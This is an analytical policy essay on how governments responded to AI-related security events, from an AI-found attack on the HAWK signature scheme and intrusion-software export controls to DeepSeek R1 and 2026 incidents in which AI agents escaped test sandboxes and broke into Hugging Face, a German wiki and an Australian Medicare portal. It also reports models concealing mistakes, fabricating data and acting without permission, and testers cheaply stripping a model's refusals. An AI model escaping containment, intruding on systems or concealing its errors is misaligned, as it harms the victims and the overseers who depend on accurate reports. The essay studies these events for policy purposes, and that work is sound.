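By 2026 the US government had a standing public process for finding weaknesses in proposed ciphers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal encryption standards, publishes candidate designs, invites anyone to attack them and eliminates some after each round. In 2022 it asked for new digital signature schemes that could withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was one of the nine candidates to reach the third round in May 2026 (NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026)). NIST had already identified HAWK's main uncertainty, which was that it relied on relatively novel assumptions that researchers needed to understand better (quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*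 (2026)).

On July 28 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had developed in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). It also sent advance copies to the US government and posted the result to NIST's public mailing list on the day of publication. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

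The attack was practical only against HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target for researchers. It reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of 67 million, and Anthropic's program could recover a working key in under four hours on one large server. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations. That is still more than anyone can carry out, but NIST wants its lowest security level to be about as hard to break as AES-128, the standard cipher with a 128-bit key, which it estimates would take 2¹⁴³ operations. The attack therefore moved HAWK-512 from slightly above NIST's threshold to far below it.

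NIST's number is a minimum set far above what anyone can break, while the export limit was a maximum that the NSA could already break. An unexpected attack that removes 42 bits of strength therefore eliminates a NIST candidate from the competition without exposing anyone's messages. HAWK's designers could have restored the margin by doubling its parameters, but that would have made it too inefficient to compete.

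The AI made a real contribution, but it built on earlier human work. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make an attack possible, and Mythos Preview found one. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent thinks he and Pulles were one modest step away, and a human reached similar results later that week. If that person knew of Anthropic's announcement, the second discovery is weaker evidence of how soon people would have found the attack without AI.

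The response could be quick and proportionate partly because Anthropic knew whom to tell. The designers were best able to check the attack, and they had entered a competition in which outsiders were expected to attack their work. The claim was also easy to test, because anyone with a recovered key could sign a message and see whether NIST's software accepted it. A second result that Anthropic published the same day, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, was much harder to check, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

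It also helped that nobody was using HAWK. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in a cryptographic system where an attack would have immediate consequences, and said the answer would need input from universities, government and industry. NIST can remove a candidate from a web page in a day, but replacing a cipher in use means changing software on millions of computers. In 2015, one in twelve popular secure sites still accepted keys that te Riele's team had shown in 1999 to be breakable.

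## Deciding what a rule covers: intrusion software and DeepSeek R1

Few dangerous technologies can be defined by a number, such as the length of an encryption key, so officials usually have to describe them in words, and the description may cover people nobody meant to restrict. In December 2013, 41 countries agreed to control exports connected with "intrusion software", to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The wording also covered much computer security work, and correcting it took four years.

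### The spyware reports behind the 2013 controls

After the Arab Spring protests of the early 2010s, revelations showed that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that abused human rights, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. Much of the evidence came from Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto. Its report *For Their Eyes Only* (2013) described attacks on activists in Bahrain with FinFisher, spyware from the British company Gamma International, and on a dissident in the United Arab Emirates with a product of the Italian company Hacking Team. The researchers had also found FinFisher control servers in 11 more countries. A server's location does not prove that the country's government was the customer, but Gamma sold FinFisher only to police and intelligence agencies, as Citizen Lab's *Shedding Light on the Surveillance Industry* notes.

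Export rules did not cover some of these products. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), a think tank, reports that France and Britain had both been criticized for allowing such exports, and each proposed a new control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member countries agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and write them into their own laws. The French proposal became a control on systems for monitoring internet traffic, which caused little trouble. The British proposal became the control on intrusion software.

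### What the words covered

The drafters defined intrusion software by what it does. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that the program runs outside instructions.

FinFisher fits this definition, but so does nearly every modern exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). For example, operating systems shuffle the locations of programs in memory to make attacks harder, which is a protective countermeasure under the definition. A researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is serious has to get past the shuffling and make the program run their own instructions. The resulting code is intrusion software even if it only opens the calculator.

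The controls applied to products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge for developing it, but not to the software itself, as Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) explained in a critique of the definitions. Experts who had taken part in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in commercial surveillance systems and leave researchers' exploits alone. Exempting the software itself meant that travellers didn't need a licence if their phones were infected with spyware. However, the controls still covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, because these also generate and deliver exploits. On a literal reading, researchers could send an exploit across a border freely but needed a licence to send an explanation of how to write it.

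Defenders who never write exploits also had reason to worry. When they clean up a hacked computer, they often find the attacker's tools and share them with colleagues abroad. The security blog addxorrol (2015) warned that the controls might forbid this sharing, and argued that a measure meant to protect privacy and free expression had done almost the opposite.

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, traced the mistake to defining software by its technical features to avoid judging anyone's intent (*The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, 2015). Export officials often regulate physical goods this way, which can work because a machine tool precise enough to make missile parts is physically different from one that isn't. With software, though, a thief and a penetration tester may use the same file.

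Privacy International, a campaign group that had wanted controls on spyware, says in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that the language must be broad enough to cover variants of a product but specific enough to exclude other products. If a rule had named FinFisher, Gamma could have escaped it by renaming the product.

### The US proposal of 2015

The European Union adopted the new controls in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015). In May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal was stricter than many researchers had feared. Exporters would need a licence for every destination but Canada, with almost no exceptions, and might have to hand over source code. The bureau confirmed that the controls covered penetration-testing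 products and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities. It would also normally refuse a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker.

The office sensibly admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked for comments, which the law did not require. One of its questions was whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections into three: many commenters said that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe their targets, that licensing would burden transactions that improve security, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Officials had tried to reassure researchers with answers to common questions, but Bratus (2015) commented that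 these resolved neither the breadth nor the ambiguity.

The United States then dropped the proposal and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text. This was slower than redrafting the American rule, but a redraft would have left the original wording in force in Europe. In December 2017 the members published three changes. They narrowed the product entries to tools for the generation, delivery, or "command and control" of intrusion software. They exempted products that only deliver basic software updates. Most importantly, they exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to those responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response covers sharing necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it.

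The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect on March 7, 2022. This time the government received only 12 comments. The drop may be partly due to the shorter comment period, but it also suggests that the new text removed most of what had alarmed people.

### One bug report under four versions

Suppose a researcher in Texas discovers a flaw in an office router made by a private German company. The researcher wants to tell the company how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and perhaps send a tool that carries out the attack so the engineers can test their fix. The table shows what each version would require if it were US law.

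| Version | Explaining the attack to the maker | Sending the maker the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 Wassenaar text | Licence | Licence |
| 2015 US proposal | Licence, with refusal likely | Licence, with refusal likely |
| 2017 Wassenaar text | No licence | Licence |
| US rule since March 2022 | No licence | No licence |

The 2015 proposal would have hindered the most useful reports the most. The first report of a flaw always concerns a zero-day, so the presumption of refusal, read literally, would have applied to it. According to the researcher's blog RCE Security, the official answers exempted a description of the flaw and its causes, but a company often needs to see how an attack works before it treats a flaw as urgent. As with the H5N1 papers in the United States, publishing everything would have avoided the need for a licence, so coordinated disclosure would have been harder than full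 publication.

The current rule depends much more on who receives something and why. A licence exception lets the researcher send the tool to the German company, unless the researcher has reason to know that someone will use it on a system without the owner's permission. If a private Chinese company had made the router, the researcher could still send that company the explanation and the tool to get the flaw fixed. But the researcher would need a licence to send the tool to a Chinese government agency, or to discuss the technique with a Chinese academic who has no part in the repair.

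The drawback is that researchers must now find out whom they are dealing with. One company told officials that this would discourage cooperation across borders, because exporters would have to check for government ties before talking to a freelance researcher. The office refused to remove the requirement, arguing that foreign governments could otherwise obtain the tools through people acting on their behalf (Federal Register, 2022). This is a fair argument, since a spyware customer could easily hire a consultant, but freelance researchers may find it hard to prove that they have no such ties.

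Officials estimated that the rule would cost the country $2,520 a year. They expected 170 extra licence applications and allowed about half an hour for each at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody supplied a better number. The estimate covers only the time needed to fill in the form. It leaves out the legal work of deciding whether a form is necessary and the conversations that researchers avoid out of caution. Almost 300 comments had been about these burdens.

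Surveillance companies, the rule's original target, have faced some enforcement. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence. A narrower rule would have been enough for that case, because a complete spying system sold to an intelligence service is very different from a bug report.

### What DeepSeek R1 showed

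On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and its reported training cost was very low. Anyone could download its weights and use them for almost any purpose. A week later, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600bn in market value in a day.

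The reported cost of about $5.6m, which many people took as the price of creating R1, covers only the final training of V3, the general-purpose model from which DeepSeek built R1. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this left out earlier research and experiments, and the figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. The final training was therefore cheap, but a newcomer with $6m could not have repeated the whole project.

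The misreading matters because if $6m were enough to build such a model from nothing, limiting China's supply of chips would achieve little. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek appeared to use Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that were by then restricted from export to China. The committee also thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy abilities from American models, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. If either claim is right, the cheap final step depended on expensive resources that the $5.6m does not include.

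### Which responses could reach the weights

Most of the first responses concerned DeepSeek's app, which sent users' data to servers in China. Within about two weeks of the release, Taiwan, Australia and Texas had banned the app from government devices. Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data after DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy terms.

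| Response | Risk it addressed | Could it reach copies of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the app on government devices | Officials' data reaching China | No |
| Italian and South Korean privacy orders | Misuse of personal data | No |
| Senator Josh Hawley's bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology | Cooperation with Chinese AI development | Yes, for Americans who download them |
| Proposed ban on federal purchases of Chinese models | Reliance on Chinese AI in government | Yes, for agencies and contractors |
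| Tighter controls on chips | Faster Chinese progress | No |

The device bans and privacy orders suited the risk they addressed. Unlike the American funding pauses, South Korea's suspension also had a condition for lifting it that the company could meet on its own. But these measures had nothing to do with R1's reasoning ability or its cost, and a mediocre chatbot with the same privacy terms would have deserved the same orders.

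They also did not apply to R1 itself when it ran elsewhere. By the end of January 2025, Microsoft was offering the model on its own cloud, where users' questions did not go to DeepSeek. An official who wants to protect data should therefore ban the app rather than the model, because banning the model would also stop people from using it safely on an American server.

Hawley's bill would have covered R1's weights, but it would mainly have restricted people who obey American law. A researcher in Boston might have broken the law by downloading R1 to look for hidden defects, while a criminal in another country could have used it freely. Existing export law didn't help either. The Biden administration had issued its rule on model weights a week before R1 appeared, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it excluded published weights. The rule also controlled technology leaving the United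 States, whereas R1 was entering the country.

Chip controls are the best response to the finding about capability, even though they cannot recall copies of a model that has already been released. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because companies need them to train the next model and to serve many users. The results so far are modest. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and that independent measures placed the model within one generation of the American frontier. Chip controls had evidently not kept Chinese developers far behind, though the gap might have been smaller without them.

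### The House report of November 2026

By late 2026, American companies had built Chinese models into their products. On November 20, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb was using versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

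The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later set up a $5bn programme to remove that equipment. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, developing American alternatives, and requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product (Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

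The data worry behind the app bans mostly disappears when a company runs a model on American servers. The chairmen accepted this, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so their case rests more on dependence and on flaws that ordinary tests may miss. The evidence on dependence is mixed. DoorDash said it might need six months to replace one Chinese model but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer raises prices or stops releasing new ones. But the chairmen are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into something else.

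A ban on Chinese models would need a definition that deals with such adaptations. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer identified the base. If "Chinese-developed" covers every descendant of a Chinese model, the ban could exclude products that American engineers have retrained and tested thoroughly. If it covers only the original, a supplier could avoid the ban with a little extra training. A bill of materials would at least show buyers where a model came from, but someone would still have to decide how much retraining should exempt it. A definition based on openness would be worse, because it would also catch American models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised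 this kind of objection in August to a proposed federal contract clause that might exclude open-source AI. On December 2 a software trade group asked Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among other benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The most serious capability finding in the report concerns attackers. An American developer had found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic announced that model. Bot Mutiny reports that testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts what American suppliers may send to a company, so it does not stop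 Zhipu from releasing its own models.

Barring federal contractors from using Zhipu's model would not stop attackers from downloading it. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea's 2025 action against the DeepSeek app concerned privacy and could not have prevented the breaches, and export rules on intrusion software would have done little against a tool that was free to download. The committees also recommended sharing threat information and strengthening defences, which would help banks whichever model attackers used.

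## Voluntary commitments after the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the South Korean breaches, an attacker used an AI model. Between July and October 2026, several developers disclosed break-ins that nobody had intended, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computers during tests or research tasks. The US government responded mainly with a voluntary accord that had no stated penalty. In June it had forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak of disputed importance, so it is reasonable to ask whether the government did too little about actual intrusions.

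The models were working as agents, meaning they chose and carried out a series of actions by themselves, using tools such as a web browser.

### Who knew about the break-ins, and when

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a website where AI developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could attack computer systems. The models escaped from the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The main attack began on July 8, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It told the public a day later, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. By the end of the month, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more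 outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

OpenAI was slower to disclose an earlier case, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees acknowledged that they had already known.

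The third case, in Australia, is the best documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords.

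| | German wiki | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Before July | From July 8 | June 19 |
| OpenAI knew | Before the press did | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Officials knew | By September 7 (EU) | By July 24 (Australia) | September 11 (email sent September 10) |
| Public knew | By September 7, from Reuters | July 16 from the victim, July 21 from OpenAI | September 24 |
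| Harm found | Agents took control of the site | Agents reached secret information and other companies' systems | Agent read non-public files; no personal data found |

The dates for officials in the first two columns are the latest possible dates. They come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) and a public notice by Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The FBI also received an alert about Hugging Face, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

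The Australian public learned of the Medicare break-in 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to discover it, during a review of "billions" of past training and test runs, and another 29 days to report it. The Australian government then took 14 days to announce it. A rule requiring prompt notice would have affected only the 29 days OpenAI took to report the break-in, less than a third of the delay, and better monitoring would have saved more time.

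But the 29 days are the hardest to defend, because during that time OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server that the government did not know about. The agent got in without an account or password, so a human attacker might have done the same. OpenAI has since said that it wanted to finish investigating before reporting the details, and has accepted that it should have shared its early results sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and the company's own account.

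Some of the remaining delay was the Australian government's fault. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it only nine days after the email arrived, and the agency that runs the portal first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. A company as large as OpenAI could have found a better address, but a government that wants early warnings also needs staff to read them promptly.

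OpenAI said it treated the wiki and Hugging Face differently because it had long regarded misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, as a research matter to describe in technical publications. It treated Hugging Face as a security incident because the break-in had damaged both companies' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The distinction would probably matter little to the owner of a hijacked website. OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, SiliconANGLE reported.

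On September 16 OpenAI published six more cases under a new disclosure framework. Models had tried to conceal mistakes, made up data or acted without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. On October 6 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more cases would follow but none as severe as those already public (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later OpenAI published another four and rated two of them "critical". That brought the total to 19, mostly from May or June, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Altman may still have been right if the earlier cases were worse, but OpenAI assigned the severity ratings itself.

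Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and a fourth on September 9. In the first three, Claude models compromised three organisations over the internet from a testing partner's systems. The test instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their targets were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. OpenAI reported a similar configuration error in outside evaluators' tests of its models. Meta's case had become public by August 6, and in September Google confirmed a case that involved three companies.

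### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later government statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. An order Trump signed the same day replaced "AI" with the new term in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

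Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
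4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" described in some accounts is almost certainly the same document under another name. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the same six companies agreed to it after the same meeting with Trump, and that it has four points on the same subjects.

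The accord created no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, JD Vance, said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord leaves room for later laws or regulations, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

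The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, whose members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

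These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. An outsider can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the audits have no completion deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a strict answer, but the question is fair because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some reason to avoid a demanding one.

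The accord only partly fits the Medicare case. Internal monitoring might well have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the break-in. But under the four layers, reports go to the company's own board, and none of the layers covers telling a victim or a government. A company could therefore follow all four and still take 29 days to send a notification email.

### Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and Australia

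On the day of the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory reviews. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was elusive and that technical progress had made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete. Trump also continued to oppose federal legislation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could act without a new statute, although Trump had left it off a list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. It had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

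The FTC has power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which suits cases where a company has misled its customers about safety. It fits the Medicare break-in less clearly, because the victim was a foreign government agency that complained about the intrusion and the late warning. As with export law in June, officials were using a power designed for a different problem. Unlike the June order, though, an investigation can establish the facts before anyone decides on a penalty.

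Private lawsuits could also lead to penalties. The plaintiffs in a California class action accuse OpenAI of breaking a state computer fraud law in the Hugging Face case, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If courts accept that argument, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their tests, regardless of the accord's gaps. If courts reject it, victims may struggle to recover anything when no person intended the break-in.

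Australia planned to go further than the United States. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the break-in "unacceptable" when he announced it, and that he ordered an urgent review. The government would take advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Albanese also said the case would inform a planned law on AI standards, which Information Age expects in 2027. Reviewing the case before legislating is sensible, but a second break-in before the law passes would fall under much the same rules as the first.

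### Did governments do too little?

Critics of the accord can point to the companies' behaviour. OpenAI concealed the wiki case until journalists found it, and it discovered or disclosed its two newer "critical" cases months after they happened. On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The accord relies on internal teams, so it works badly if executives can ignore them. A board committee is meant to prevent this, but nobody outside the company can make it act. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

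OpenAI also weakened the case for leaving safety entirely to industry self-regulation. In September it said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

The known harm, however, was limited. Investigators found no stolen medical records, and nobody has reported lasting damage to the Medicare portal. Much of the information came from the developers, which searched old records and published cases that outsiders might never have discovered. They also started repairs without waiting for an order. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said it was monitoring its agents' tools and actions more closely. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step" but notes that other questions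 remain unanswered.

Limited harm is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because investigators can count only the harm they find. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in omitted some of the affected organisations, and nobody noticed any trace of the Medicare agent for almost two months. Luck may also have limited the harm, since the system the Medicare agent entered held no sensitive personal information. The same behaviour on a hospital's network could have been far more serious, so officials should base their response on the harm a future break-in might cause as well as the harm already found.

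A hasty law is also risky. Officials needed four years to correct the 2013 wording on intrusion software, and a law about "unintended access" could be just as troublesome. Agents visit huge numbers of web pages, and some will follow a link that a site's owner did not mean to expose. If developers had to report every such event across billions of runs, officials would get far more reports than they could read.

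The decision rule favors controls on testing over suspending the models on sale. Here p is 1 because the break-ins happened, and the share s is close to zero because an accident caused by a developer's own agent would not have happened some other way. Controls on testing have a high e because the developer runs or commissions the tests and can keep them off the internet. Suspending the models on sale would have had a very low e in the Medicare case, because the agent was internal and no customer could use it. Officials were right not to respond with another shutdown of that kind.

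Late notice needs a different remedy, a duty to warn the victim. A developer that has confirmed a break-in and knows whose system it was can send a short warning the same day with almost no effort. The warning lets the owner close the security hole and look for other intruders, so it is worth sending even if the expected harm is modest. The duty would also avoid most of the problem with trivial reports, because it would apply only to confirmed intrusions. Some state and EU rules already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators, but the American response was too small on this point because the accord added nothing for victims.

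### Why the jailbreak drew the stronger response

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter about Fable 5 a day after Amazon's chief executive warned the Treasury secretary. The accord came 70 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, and it restricted no model. The Fable 5 jailbreak had produced results that weaker models could match, whereas the agents had entered real systems without permission. If officials had responded only to the strength of the evidence, their response to the break-ins should have been more severe than their response to the jailbreak.

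This does not prove that the September response was too weak, because the June order may have been too strong. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

One explanation is timing. Fable 5 was on sale when officials heard about the jailbreak, so they could still hope to prevent attacks. By the time the public learned of the break-ins, the agents had stopped, so the remaining task was to prevent a repeat, which takes longer and looks less urgent. Timing explains the slower pace better than it explains the lack of a penalty.

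Officials may also have chosen a voluntary accord because they had no quick compulsory measure that fit the problem. The Commerce Department could already stop foreigners from using a model, but an export order would not have kept an American company's test agent from getting onto the internet. Still, officials could have asked Congress for a suitable measure, which Trump opposed.

Anthropic also annoyed officials by declining to withdraw Fable 5 and calling the jailbreak minor, whereas OpenAI admitted fault and promised changes after the Hugging Face incident. Governments are often more lenient with companies that cooperate, which may encourage others to come forward, but leniency does not help a victim who learned of a break-in three months late.

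Political favouritism may also explain the June order, given Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon. The break-ins partly test this explanation, because Anthropic had four cases of its own. If hostility to the company were the main cause of the order, those cases would have been an obvious excuse for another. Instead, Amodei was invited to sign the accord alongside the others. However, relations may have improved in between, and the FTC's demand for testimony shows Anthropic was still under pressure from at least one agency.

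The number of companies involved may also have discouraged a government order. In June, officials could single out one model from one developer. By late September, four of the six signatories had reported break-ins. A comparable order would then have meant admitting that the problem was industry-wide, and it would have affected much of the American industry when the president wanted it to move faster.

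Officials may also have learned from the events of June. The export order had drawn a lawsuit and protests from security experts, and the milder request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 followed within two weeks. That request suggests that officials were already moving towards voluntary arrangements before the agents reached Hugging Face, but they may equally have simply preferred to deal with a company that agreed. Memos from the two decisions might show which explanation is right, if officials recorded why they rejected the alternatives.

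## Scales for the severity of a finding

When officials dealt with the Fable 5 jailbreak in June and the agents' break-ins in September, they had no common scale for comparing their severity. Software security has had one for nearly two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. In July 2026, Anthropic adapted the idea into a draft scale for jailbreaks.

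Jailbreaks need grading because nobody can eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

### How a software flaw gets its score

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which rates the severity of security flaws. To score a flaw, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions. Some are about how easily an attacker can exploit it, such as whether the attack works over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account. Others are about impact, such as whether the attacker can read data, change it or shut the system down. FIRST defines these "base" metrics as features of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. Analysts can then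 adjust the score for current threats and their own organisation's circumstances.

Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, became public in December 2021 and has a base score of 10. An attacker could use it to take over a machine remotely, without an account or any help from a user.

CVSS scores come from expert judgement. For version 4.0, according to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups. They ranked the groups from these comparisons, then fitted the ranking to score bands, with 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 to 10.0 as critical. A score therefore shows how a flaw ranks against others, so a flaw that scores 8 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 4.

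A severe flaw may also pose little risk. A flaw gets the same CVSS base score on a hospital's public website as on a test machine with no network connection, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A rival system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Organisations that use it can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure that takes more account of context. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a similar criticism of tests of AI models' hacking abilities.

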